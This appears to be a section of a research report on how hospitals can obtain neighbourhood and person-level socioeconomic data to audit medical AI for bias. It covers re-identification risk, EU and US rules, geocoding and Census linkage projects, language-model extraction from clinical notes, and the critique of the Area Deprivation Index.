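Replacing each patient's tract code with the neighbourhood's exact statistics gives very little privacy protection, because the Census Bureau publishes those statistics by tract and they can be matched to find the code.

Suppose a file records that 14.3% of the people in a patient's tract are poor, 7.9% of households have no car and 31.6% of adults have a degree. If each figure could plausibly take 200 values, the three together allow 8 million combinations (200 × 200 × 200), far more than the 84,414 tracts. The figures tend to move together, so fewer combinations are realistic, but most tracts would still have a unique one. Anyone with the public census table could use it to find the patient's tract in seconds.

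The tool in *NeighborhoodMatcher Paper* matches participants to tracts by comparing their neighbourhood figures. It accepts a tract if every figure falls within a set tolerance, then copies a further statistic from that tract to the participant. Its developers present it as a way to protect privacy, since it needs no address, but the same procedure would help someone trying to recover a deleted location.

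The tool replaces the official tract code with an alias made by a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed string that is hard to reverse. But there are only 84,414 tract codes, so if the method is public and uses no secret key, an outsider can hash them all and find the match. HHS therefore treats a hash without a secret key as an identifying code under Safe Harbor. A random alias avoids this weakness, but exact statistics stored next to it can still identify the tract.

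Rounding the measures protects privacy better than releasing exact values. If the file shows only that a patient's tract is in the poorest fifth of the country, the patient could live in any of about 17,000 tracts. Five measures, each in fifths, allow 3,125 combinations, or 27 tracts per combination on average. But the hospital's name is often public, and if nearly all its patients live in a metropolitan area of 500 tracts, there are more combinations than tracts, so many tracts will still have a unique combination. One measure in fifths would leave around 100 possible tracts with 400,000 people, assuming the local tracts are spread evenly across the national fifths.

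The safest public file has one or two coarse neighbourhood measures, chosen for the question being studied. Yang and colleagues used counties instead, and lost most of the detail about where in Massachusetts a patient lived. Hospitals can also link the data internally or exchange coded identifiers, as the linkage projects do.

### European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. It still applies when a code replaces the person's name, if someone could reasonably link the two. The EU has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers, so a hospital has to judge whether a file is anonymous.

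Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of certain sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or research under suitable safeguards. It covers data on health and racial or ethnic origin, but not income, education or type of insurance, which a hospital can use on an ordinary legal ground. An audit that uses these attributes still needs an Article 9 exception, because the auditor also needs diagnoses, and a file containing diagnoses is health data.

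A neighbourhood field could also itself count as sensitive data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the special protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. The case concerned publishing the names of officials' partners, from which readers could infer sexual orientation. A field that identifies a tract-sized area might raise the same question if nearly all the area's residents belong to one ethnic group.

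The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with bias more directly. Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination. In exceptional cases they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do this, but only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not suffice. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected.

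The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, changed both the duty and the permission. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also extends the permission to organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, and to systems outside the high-risk class. The European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but the Parliament and member states kept the strict one.

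For income, the permission changes little, since the GDPR does not list income as a special category of data. European auditors usually lack the data itself. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, may help. It will require hospitals and other holders of health data, including data on socioeconomic determinants of health, to make them available for approved purposes such as testing and evaluating medical AI. A public body in each country will issue permits, and researchers will work in secure computing environments from which they can take only anonymous results. They will be prohibited from trying to identify anyone, and patients will be able to opt out.

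Most of the European Health Data Space regulation's rules on reusing health data apply from March 2029, and those for data on socioeconomic determinants apply from March 2031. The regulation covers only data that somebody already holds, so a hospital that has never asked about income will have no income data to share. If poorer patients opt out more often than others, the shared records will under-represent them.

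### US rules on bias in clinical tools

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 HHS issued a rule under Section 1557 that covers "patient care decision support tools" in § 92.210. The term includes paper flowcharts for sorting emergency patients as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. According to the American College of Radiology, hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify relevant uses of these tools. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

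Income and insurance type are not protected characteristics under this rule. If a hospital learned that a model missed three times as many sick patients among the poor as among other patients, § 92.210 would not require it to act unless the gap also followed race or another protected characteristic. The duty to identify tools is even narrower, because it covers only tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic. A model that takes only an X-ray has no such input in the ordinary sense, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to its use.

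Section 92.210 remains in force as of December 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only to the extent that they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to cover gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule stands.

Enforcement is much less certain. The American College of Radiology warned in 2025 that changing policy priorities, a major reorganisation of HHS and the removal of online compliance resources had made the department's intentions less clear. In July 2026, HHS (2026) ended "disparate-impact liability" under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact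 Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the old regulations covered practices with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. The change took effect immediately, without public comment.

A fairness gap in an AI model is nearly always unintended. The July rule amended the Title VI regulations but not § 92.210, so it did not repeal the duty to look for risky tools. However, it makes HHS action against a hospital over an error gap alone less certain.

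The other US rule applied to electronic health record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified products. From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including how its developer had tested it and tried to keep it fair. One of the 31 was whether the tool used social determinants as inputs, a subject § 92.210 does not mention.

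That requirement ends on 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5, removes or revises many certification requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists these sets of facts, known as AI "model cards", among the items the rule eliminates. The rule also removes the developer's duty to manage the risks of its predictive tools.

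Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports ONC's reasons for the removal, which were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments on the proposal opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards were for the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. This seems the better argument for audits, since a doctor is unlikely to compare error rates by insurance type while treating patients. The same blog also points out that the FDA does not review many of these tools.

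Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) includes sample clauses and a checklist to use before buying. A large hospital system may well get this information, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and probably has nobody whose job is to review it.

### The argument over privacy and fairness

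One reason for strict limits is that de-identification can fail. HHS acknowledges that even a properly de-identified file carries some risk of re-identification. A hospital cannot recall a public file once people have copied it, and data that are safe today may become identifiable when someone publishes a new register. Some experts therefore approve a file only for a limited time.

People who hold the data legally can also misuse it. PYMNTS's *AI, Medicine, and Social Determinants of Health Data* (2026) warns of proxy discrimination, in which an apparently neutral variable reproduces a protected characteristic. A neighbourhood score that a hospital collected for an audit could become an input to a model used to decide who gets extra care. Governments can also put the data to new uses. In June 2025, federal health officials gave the Department of Homeland Security personal data, including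 addresses and immigration status, on Medicaid enrollees from several states, and states sued to stop the sharing.

Some communities have particular reason to be wary of sharing personal information. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to study the disease. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research, and scientists later used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. If people from such communities decline to answer questions about income or stay away from care, this also weakens the audit, because the patients it was supposed to protect will be disproportionately missing from the data.

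Removing patient data to protect privacy can also hide harm. Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues (2021) note in *FUTURE-AI*, a set of guidelines for AI in medical imaging, that anonymisation does not always preserve sex, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, which makes bias harder to address. They recommend keeping such key variables with the images where privacy law and consent allow. Removing these fields does not make a model treat patients equally, and the model may still pick up signs of social status from the images.

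A hospital also risks a fine and a scandal if it releases an identifiable file, but it breaks none of the US rules described here if it never checks how its models perform across income groups. Patients whose disease a model missed are unlikely to find out why. A cautious legal department will therefore tend to refuse requests for neighbourhood data, even when the law would allow a coarse version.

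How much privacy conflicts with checking for discrimination depends on who does the audit. A hospital can link addresses to census data on its own computers, compare error rates and publish only a table, provided no cell covers just a handful of patients. Outsiders then have to trust the hospital's work, and one hospital may have too few patients in a small group to measure a gap reliably. Pooling records from several hospitals would make these groups larger, but it means moving data between institutions, where limits on sharing location matter most. For comparing rich and poor neighbourhoods, income grouped into fifths is usually enough. An audit concerned with air pollution or distance to a clinic needs a more exact location, which is better shared through a secure environment or a data use agreement than as a public download.

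## Linkage and text-extraction projects

A hospital that has never asked patients about income can still get some social data from the records it holds. It can look up the neighbourhood around a patient's address, send names and birth dates to the Census Bureau, which may have survey answers from the same people, or use a language model to extract social information from clinicians' notes. Projects have tried all three methods, and each misses some patients, often the ones an auditor most wants to find.

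### From an address to a neighbourhood measure

Geocoding software standardizes a street address, finds the street in a digital map and estimates where along it the house stands. A further step finds the census tract that contains that point. Researchers can then use the tract code to look up income, schooling or housing data in public tables.

Abdallah and colleagues did this at the University of Southern California for 554,562 patients who had agreed to take part in research and had valid addresses. Their method keeps addresses and medical records apart:

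1. The research database gives each patient a random code and keeps the list that matches codes to patients.
2. Staff copy the codes and addresses, including previous addresses, to a separate server inside the university. The medical records stay behind.
3. Mapping software on that server geocodes each address and gives it a random code of its own. The list that matches these codes to addresses never leaves the server.
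4. The server exports the codes with tract-level data, but without addresses or coordinates.
5. The research database uses its list from step 1 to put the neighbourhood data into each patient's record.

An intruder on the mapping server would find addresses but no diagnoses. The team also downloaded public data as whole national tables, because requesting particular tracts would show where patients live. Five of the six datasets took about ten seconds each. The sixth, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, took just over eight minutes and needed refreshing once a month.

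The paper calls the mapping software a "minimal-cost solution" but gives no price. The main running cost it describes is staff time for maintaining the server and checking the results. Because this work is slow, the university geocodes its whole patient population only once every two years, with extra runs for particular research projects. A patient who moves just after a run could remain recorded in their old neighbourhood for nearly two years.

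To speed this up, the university plans to send addresses to an outside geocoding service, which averaged 0.27 seconds per address in a trial. At that rate, geocoding one address for every patient in the project would take about 42 hours, so the planned weekly updates look feasible. But the service may store the addresses along with the name of the computer that sent them. If that name pointed to a hospital, the log would in effect list patients' home addresses. The university will therefore use a computer with a random name, and its compliance department has approved the plan. This protects patients only as long as nobody can tell who sent the addresses, and a set of half a million homes around Los Angeles might hint at the sender. Abdallah and colleagues mention a stricter view, that in-house geocoding may be the only way to comply with HIPAA.

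### Pipelines for several hospitals

Studies across several hospitals need every site to geocode addresses in the same way without sending them to a central office. Schappe and colleagues built a pipeline for this at Duke University around DeGAUSS, a free geocoding program. DeGAUSS comes as a "container", a single file that holds the software and its street map, so each hospital can run an identical copy on its own computers without online lookups. The pipeline then adds neighbourhood data from a set of 77 fields and removes identifying details, and the hospital shares only the result.

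That last step needs care because exact neighbourhood statistics can identify a tract. Hospitals can add random noise or trim extreme values within the pipeline, but both are optional.

*Unlocking Health Insights with SDoH Data* (Hu, Adiyeke and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Florida tool that uses the same geocoder but links the data on a website. The hospital geocodes its addresses locally, uploads a file of tract codes and chooses a dataset, such as the Social Vulnerability Index. The website returns the linked file, which the server deletes after seven days. This spares a small hospital the work of collecting and updating the tables, but the tract codes leave the hospital. Hu and colleagues describe the codes and coordinates as de-identified, but HIPAA's Safe Harbor method requires removing both, so a hospital would need another legal basis for the upload.

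| | Southern California | Duke | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | one university's patients | studies across several hospitals | any registered user |
| Where geocoding happens | local server, with an outside service planned | each hospital's own computers | each hospital's own computers |
| What leaves the institution | nothing at present | neighbourhood measures | tract codes |
| Published test of accuracy | none | comparison with a commercial geocoder | none |

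Duke tested DeGAUSS against a commercial geocoder on the addresses of patients referred for abdominal transplants. DeGAUSS placed 13,262 of 13,562 addresses, or 97.8%. The commercial tool had already placed all 13,562, so the figure excludes any addresses that neither program could place.

The two programs put 4.6% of addresses in different tracts and 6.7% in different block groups. For rural addresses, they disagreed on the block group 13% of the time. The two locations were less than 1,000 feet apart for 92% of addresses, but more than ten miles apart for nearly 100 metropolitan addresses, possibly because a program matched the address to a street of the same name in another town. Nobody checked the true locations, so it is unknown which program was wrong when they disagreed, and both could be wrong even when they agreed.

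Disagreement about the tract does not always affect an audit's results, since neighbouring tracts often fall in the same income band. Schappe and colleagues also found no clear difference between deprived and well-off neighbourhoods in the amount of disagreement. Geocoding error is therefore less of a concern when an audit compares poor and rich areas of a city than when it compares rural and urban patients.

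### Missing, wrong and old addresses

A post office box does not show where a person lives, and an old-style rural route number identifies a delivery route but not a house. *Geographic bias related to geocoding in epidemiologic studies* reports that 26% of the prostate cancer cases in Virginia's registry from the 1990s could not be placed in a census tract, and about 73% of these had post office box or rural route addresses. Leaving out the unplaced cases removed a large part of the rural population.

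Cleaning up addresses fixes only some kinds of error. In *Identifying risk factors for healthcare-associated infections*, another older study, 79% of hospital records geocoded at the first attempt and 84% after corrections. The researchers placed all 291 records that gave a facility name instead of a street address, but could not place the 266 patients with no address. Even when a nursing home is placed correctly, the income of the tract around it may have little to do with how its residents lived before they moved in.

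Even within one county, software can have more trouble locating addresses for some types of housing than for others. In Olmsted County, Minnesota, *Mobile home residence as a risk factor for adverse events among children* found that 85.5% of mobile home addresses needed manual review, compared with 6.8% of other addresses. A hospital that dropped every address its software could not place would have lost most of the children in mobile homes. *Use of attribute association error probability estimates to evaluate quality* says that address errors most affect the records of racial and ethnic minorities, poorer people and rural residents.

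This pattern is not universal. In *Increased Density of Mobile Health Unit Encounters*, a recent study of mobile clinics in Detroit, researchers matched 98% of addresses to a location, and failures were slightly less common for Black patients (2%) than for others (3%). Corrections to misspelled addresses were no more common in poorer areas. Detroit has ordinary street addresses, which probably explains much of the difference from the earlier pattern. An auditor can easily check whether a hospital's failures are uneven by comparing the insurance, race and age of patients whose addresses could not be matched with those of other patients.

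An address that was correct when recorded can also go out of date. Hospitals check addresses when patients register for a visit, so their records may hold a useful history of moves. But *Application of Place-Based Methods to Lung Transplant Medicine* notes that a hospital captures this history only when patients use it. Someone who loses a flat and doesn't visit the hospital for three years will still appear to live there. Researchers can make the problem worse by taking whichever address is current on the day they extract the data, as in *Augmenting electronic health record data with social and environmental determinant of health*, a study of asthma attacks. An auditor testing a model on a 2018 scan needs the patient's 2018 address. The Duke pipeline leaves the analyst to match these dates.

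One precaution is to compare addresses from two sources. *Predicting health-related social needs in Medicaid and Medicare populations using machine learning* describes a Texas project that had addresses from a survey and from hospital records, and dropped 2,814 records in which the two were more than a kilometre apart. That rule removes bad addresses, but it also removes people who have just moved, some of whom will have moved because they could not pay the rent.

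Homeless patients are the hardest to link to a neighborhood. They may give the address of a shelter or a relative, or no address. If the relative lives in a well-off suburb, the software will geocode the address without warning, and the audit will count the patient as well off. Frequent moves may also be informative. *Change in address in electronic health records as an early marker* uses the records of 1,068,311 adults at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago to study address changes as an early sign of homelessness. It includes only people with at least three visits spread over three different years, so it leaves out those who rarely see a doctor.

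### Linking people through the Census Bureau

Even a perfect address gives only a neighbourhood average. To get data on a patient's own education or income, US researchers can use the Census Bureau, which can link medical records to the same person's survey answers without showing the researchers any names.

*Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A health care organisation sends its records to the bureau under a legal agreement. Software compares each patient's Social Security number, name, birth date, sex and address with a reference file the bureau built from censuses, surveys and other federal records. It looks for an exact match first, then a probable one if that fails. Each matched patient gets a Protected Identification Key, an anonymous code that stands for the same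 person in all the bureau's demographic files. Staff then delete the name, address and Social Security number, and researchers use the key to join the files.

The U.S. Census Bureau restricts access to the data it links. According to its *Data Ingest and Linkage* page, only a small staff can open an incoming file before its identifying details are removed. Researchers work in a secure computing environment and swear a lifelong oath to protect the data, according to the bureau's *About the EHealth Program* page. Title 13 of the US Code allows the bureau to use the information only for statistics and requires it to keep individual answers confidential.

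A cell with only one or two people could reveal someone's diagnosis, so even a table of results needs approval from the bureau's Disclosure Review Board before release. Ouyang and colleagues also had to add random noise to their counts. Noise hardly affects a count of 60,000, but it could noticeably change a miss rate based on 6 missed patients out of 20.

The same rules make it very unlikely that anyone could publish a set of X-rays with census income attached, because that would release individual survey answers rather than statistics. Even with names removed, anyone with another copy of an X-ray, such as the hospital that took it, could match the two and learn the patient's income. To audit a model, the hospital would instead have to run it, send the bureau each patient's prediction, true diagnosis and identifying details, and get back an approved table of error rates by income. Other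 researchers could not test a new model on the same patients without repeating this process.

The method also provides survey data for fewer patients than it matches. *Linking Electronic Health Records to the American Community Survey* (2022) reports a trial with about 200,000 patients of a health system in the southeastern United States. The bureau assigned keys to 94% of them. But income and education come from the American Community Survey, which covers only a sample of households each year. Of the patients with keys, 15.5% had been in the survey at any time from 2001 to 2017, which leaves about 29,000 patients, or 15% of those sent. At the same rate, a test set of 10,000 X-ray patients would shrink to roughly 1,500, and some of their answers would be many years older than the scan.

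National projects can start with far more people. *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality* (Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues, 2025) used the keys to compare neighbourhood scores with patients' own education, poverty and occupation in a study of more than 2.8 million primary care patients. Few hospitals that want to audit a model will have that many patients.

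Some kinds of patient are more likely than others to get no key. *Addressing Health Disparities by Integrating Electronic Health Records with Census Data* (Limburg, Motro and colleagues, 2022) estimated how likely different kinds of patient at a southeastern health system were to get one. The examples below are for men born in 1985 or later who lived in the state.

| Race and ethnicity in the record | Language | Insurance | Chance of getting a key |
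|---|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | English | private | 99.6% |
| Other race, Hispanic | English | private | 97.3% |
| Other race, Hispanic | Spanish | private | 86.6% |
| Other race, Hispanic | Spanish | uninsured or self-pay | 35.3% |

The most likely reason is that matching relies heavily on Social Security numbers, which people born abroad are less likely to have. When a patient has no number, the software has to use names and addresses, and it may fail if the patient has two surnames or moves often. These figures come from an early report on a single health system. In Ouyang and colleagues' national data, 97.7% of eligible patients got a key, and the rate differed little by race or ethnicity in an earlier check on part of the same data. A comparison by race alone could still hide a low rate among uninsured people who speak only Spanish.

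In a hypothetical group, 35% of sick patients have linkage keys, and a model misses 20% of those with keys and 40% of those without. The group's true miss rate is 33%, but an audit limited to patients with keys would report 20%.

Researchers often try to correct for failed matches by giving more weight to the patients who matched. *Linking Survey and Administrative Data to Measure Income, Inequality, and Mobility* describes the usual method, which divides each person's weight by their estimated chance of getting a key. A patient with a 35.3% chance would count about 2.8 times. This restores the group's share of the total, but it would not correct the miss rate in the example, because the model still misses 20% of the linked patients however much they count. Weighting works only if the unlinked patients resemble linked patients with the same recorded characteristics.

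Linkage failures sometimes do little harm. *Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health* linked English mental health records to the 2011 census and matched only 50.4% of them, with the lowest rates among young adults, people in deprived areas and ethnic minorities. Weighting barely changed its mortality estimates, but a model's errors might depend more strongly than mortality does on whatever kept people out of the census.

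Auditors can also use person-level linkage to check data that a hospital already has. Ouyang and colleagues linked the medical records of 5.86 million primary care patients to their census answers. Race or ethnicity was missing from the medical record for 19.3% of patients and differed from the census answer for another 8.0%. The gap in diagnosed type 2 diabetes between Pacific Islander and white patients was 1.4 percentage points using the medical records and 5.5 points using the census answers. The researchers do not treat either source as the truth, since people sometimes answer differently from one census to the next. Changing the source of the group labels can therefore change a gap measured in an audit by several points, even if the patients and their care are the same.

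### Reading clinical notes

A language model can search thousands of free-text notes for remarks that a patient has lost a job or sleeps in a car. The notes describe the individual patient, and searching them does not require sending a name or address to another institution.

*Annotation dataset of social determinants of health from MIMIC-III Clinical Care Database* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early text-extraction project. The team labelled 800 notes from 770 cancer patients in Boston, sentence by sentence, for six topics: employment, housing, transport, having a child under 18, relationships and social support. It then trained models to find any mention of a topic and, as a separate task, to find mentions that suggested a need for help, such as unemployment. For testing, the team also labelled 200 notes from other cancer patients and 200 from MIMIC-III, a database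 of intensive-care patients at another Boston hospital.

Two people independently labelled 300 of the notes and did not always agree about what a sentence meant. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for any mention and 0.76 for mentions that suggested a need. Some of that uncertainty carries over to a model trained on such labels.

The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's findings that are correct) and recall (the share of true mentions that it finds):

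F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the accompanying journal paper, *Large Language Models to Identify Social Determinants of Health in Electronic Health Records*, the best models had an average F1 of 0.71 for any mention of a social determinant and 0.70 for mentions that suggested a need. They did much better at the simpler task of flagging patients with at least one such need, finding 93.8% of them, compared with 2.0% for diagnosis codes. The models are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what a hospital could achieve today.

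SBDH-Reader, a more recent system from the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, needs no special training. Its developers wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model OpenAI released in 2024, and had it return labels with the supporting passages. When the same kind of mistake appeared in several notes, they added a rule to the instructions. Guevara's team had tested commercial models only on made-up sentences because it could not send patient data to those models. The Texas team ran GPT-4o in the university's private cloud account, under contracts that prevent OpenAI and other customers from accessing the data.

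In September 2026 the developers released the notes they had used, with corrected labels. *MIMIC-III-Ext-SBDH* (Gu, He and Yang, 2026) describes 7,225 notes from 6,382 patients: Guevara's 200 MIMIC-III notes and 7,025 discharge summaries from another project. The labels cover employment, housing, marital status, alcohol, tobacco and drugs. When the developers checked the model's apparent mistakes, they found that some of the original human labels were wrong, and a panel of three people corrected 68 labels.

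These corrections improve the data but make the notes a weaker test of SBDH-Reader. The developers wrote the instructions using the same notes, and they found the wrong labels by checking where the model's output differed from the original labels. This search would probably have missed any mistake that the model and the original reader both made. A fair measure of accuracy requires notes that were not used to write the instructions, preferably from another hospital.

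The labels are also less suited to a fairness audit than their names suggest. In the discharge summaries, the education label shows only that the note mentions the patient's education, so a professor and someone who left school at 14 get the same value. The employment label groups retired people with the unemployed, so an audit by employment would largely compare age groups. There is no label for income. MIMIC-III also uses different patient ID numbers from the newer database that accompanies the public MIMIC chest X-rays, so an auditor cannot simply attach the labels to the images.

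Even a perfect text-extraction model can find only what a clinician asked about and wrote down. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a housing problem and the notes mention it for 40 of them. A model with 95% recall on those mentions will find 38 patients. That recall looks excellent, but the other 62 patients with housing problems are still in the comparison group. Newer language models may find the two missed mentions, but not the 60 patients whose notes don't mention housing problems.

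Clinicians' notes also depend on which patients they think to ask. A doctor may ask about housing when a patient looks unwell or poor, but not when the patient is well dressed. Gu and colleagues warn that the notes may be incomplete or inaccurate, or may reflect the writer's bias. Guevara's team took its MIMIC-III notes only from patients whom a social worker had written about at least once. This is a sensible way to find examples for testing a model, but it would misrepresent how common social problems are. An audit should keep "not mentioned" as a separate group, as it should with patients whom nobody screened.

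### Public neighbourhood files and repeat audits

Address linkage also depends on public tables that may change or disappear. Of the 41 datasets that Hu and colleagues list for the Florida tool, 36 come from federal agencies. Several of the others, including the Area Deprivation Index, rely on federal census figures.

In early 2025 some of these files became unavailable. On 31 January the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took down many web pages, including those for the Social Vulnerability Index and the Environmental Justice Index, both of which the Florida tool offers for linkage. On 11 February a federal judge ordered the government to restore the pages. Also in February, the Environmental Protection Agency took down EJScreen, its map of pollution and local demographics, and outside groups published a copy.

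Researchers also copied files as a precaution. In March 2025 someone deposited the social determinants database of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in a data archive in Ann Arbor, Michigan (AHRQ, 2025). The database contains measures of income, education, housing, transport and insurance by county, ZIP code and census tract. The deposit does not show that the agency withdrew the original. The archive distributes the files as received and has not checked them, so a careful user would compare them with an official copy where one exists.

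An audit can be impossible to repeat if a file is missing or has been replaced by a newer version under the same name. Scores such as the Area Deprivation Index rank neighbourhoods against one another, so a patient can shift from the second-poorest fifth to the poorest without changing address or becoming poorer. Tract boundaries also change after each census. The Duke test combined street maps from 2021, a deprivation ranking from 2018 and a rural classification from 2010. Repeating it with the latest version of each could place the same addresses in different groups.

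The safest course is to store the exact neighbourhood table with the audit and record its version, year and census boundaries. The University of Southern California's practice of keeping local copies makes this easy, as long as each monthly refresh does not overwrite the last one. A hospital that relies on a website for linkage should save the linked results before the site deletes them. If the hospital keeps only the final error rates, nobody can later tell whether a smaller gap between rich and poor neighbourhoods came from a better model or a different table.

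## Validation studies of neighbourhood measures

Once a hospital has geocoded its patients' addresses, it can attach a neighbourhood score to every record within minutes. Studies comparing these scores with patients' own income, years of schooling and ability to pay for food usually find a weak match. Yet the scores predict some illnesses at least as well as a patient's own income or education does, so their value to an auditor depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

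### How the three main indices work

An auditor can use a single census figure, such as a tract's median income, or an index that combines several. Three indices are common in US health research.

Gopal Singh published the Area Deprivation Index (ADI) in 2003. It has 17 inputs covering income, education, employment and housing, with the heaviest weights on poverty, income and education, as Rollings, Noppert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices*. Singh found the weights by factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for the combination of related measures that best forms a single scale. The score of a neighbourhood is then a sum over the 17 inputs:

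score = Σ weight × (neighbourhood's value − average value) ÷ standard deviation

Standardising an input means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a neighbourhood from that average. This puts dollars and percentages on the same scale, so an input does not count for more just because its numbers are bigger. The University of Wisconsin maintains the version of the Area Deprivation Index that most researchers download, on its Neighborhood Atlas website. This version gives each block group a national percentile and a rank within its state.

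The CDC designed the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) to find communities that would need the most help in a disaster. It ranks each census tract on every input, adds up the ranks and ranks the totals, so an input measured in dollars cannot outweigh the others. The older version has 15 inputs, and the newer one, which Ng, Zhang and Kowal describe in *Validating the Social Vulnerability Index for alternative geographies in the United States*, has 16.

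The Robert Graham Center, a primary care research group in Washington, calculates the Social Deprivation Index (SDI) from only seven inputs. *Social Risk Briefing* (2022), from ASPE, the HHS planning office, lists these inputs and the four themes of the SVI.

| | ADI (Wisconsin version) | SVI | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 17 | 15 or 16 | 7 |
| Subjects | income, education, employment, housing | socioeconomic status; household composition and disability; minority status and language; housing and transport | poverty, schooling, single parents, renting, overcrowding, car access, unemployment |
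| Smallest area | block group | tract | tract |
| Uses home values | yes | no | no |
| Uses race or ethnicity | no | yes | no |

The SVI includes the share of residents from minority groups, so an auditor who compares a gap by race with a gap by SVI can't fully separate race from neighbourhood vulnerability. The SDI counts renting and not having a car as signs of deprivation, which works better in a small town than in Manhattan, where many wealthy people rent and don't own cars.

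### The dispute over home values

The Wisconsin version of the ADI multiplies Singh's weights by raw census figures, although those weights only make sense for standardised inputs. A typical home value is in the hundreds of thousands, while a poverty rate is a fraction between 0 and 1, so home value affects the score far more than the poverty rate does.

According to the University at Albany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed*, university researchers Hannan, Wu and Cozzens found areas of downstate New York with expensive homes that the index rated as having very little deprivation, despite high poverty, high unemployment and little education.

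In *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, Petterson (2023) rebuilt the index from census data. The table shows the arithmetic for four of the 17 inputs, using a hypothetical block group that is worse off than 85% of the country on each of them.

| Input | Weight | Raw value | Weight × raw value | Share of raw score | Share of standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median home value | −0.0688 | $96,800 | −6,660 | 64.1% | 4.5% |
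| Median income | −0.0977 | $36,854 | −3,601 | 34.7% | 7.8% |
| Median rent | −0.0781 | $692 | −54 | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Poverty rate | 0.0977 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.0% | 7.1% |

Home value and income make up 98.8% of the raw score. The weights for income and poverty are the same size, so a rise in the poverty rate from zero to 100% would change the raw score by as much as a one-dollar fall in median income.

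Petterson's raw scores reproduced the published Wisconsin rankings almost exactly, with a correlation above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). This is very strong evidence that Wisconsin calculates them this way. Scores based only on home value and income reproduced the rankings about as well. With standardised inputs, the correlation fell to 0.72.

The effect is large where housing is unusually expensive or cheap. Nearly all of Washington, DC, ranks among the least deprived 30% of the country. When Petterson standardised the inputs, the share of block groups reaching the 85th percentile of deprivation rose from 1.5% to 16.0% in California and fell from 30% to 13.2% in Kansas. The census figure for home values also covers only owner-occupied homes, so a few expensive houses can make a neighbourhood of poor tenants look well off.

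The makers defend the index on its record. In July 2023, their research centre announced a formal reply by Powell, Sheehy and Kind, titled *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool* ("social exposome" is their term for the social conditions a person lives in). In the passage that Petterson quotes, they describe the criticism as opinion without "a well-validated and thoroughly evaluated alternative solution" and point to nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed articles. On its current page, *About the Neighborhood Atlas® and Area Deprivation Index (ADI)*, the centre puts the number at over 2,500 and warns users to apply the index only to block groups, because linking it to tracts or ZIP codes introduces error.

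Those articles are good evidence that the Wisconsin rankings predict health, but not that the other 15 inputs contribute anything. The critics are right about the arithmetic, and Petterson points out that almost any decent measure of deprivation, including the plain poverty rate, predicts health.

It is less clear how much harm the error does. Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026), in *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, compared the Wisconsin rankings with their own corrected index, ReADI. The two differed by at least 20 percentile points in 26% of block groups. In tracts with disagreements that large, ReADI explained about six percentage points more of the variation in life expectancy. It had no significant advantage in the other tracts, which made up more than three-quarters of the total.

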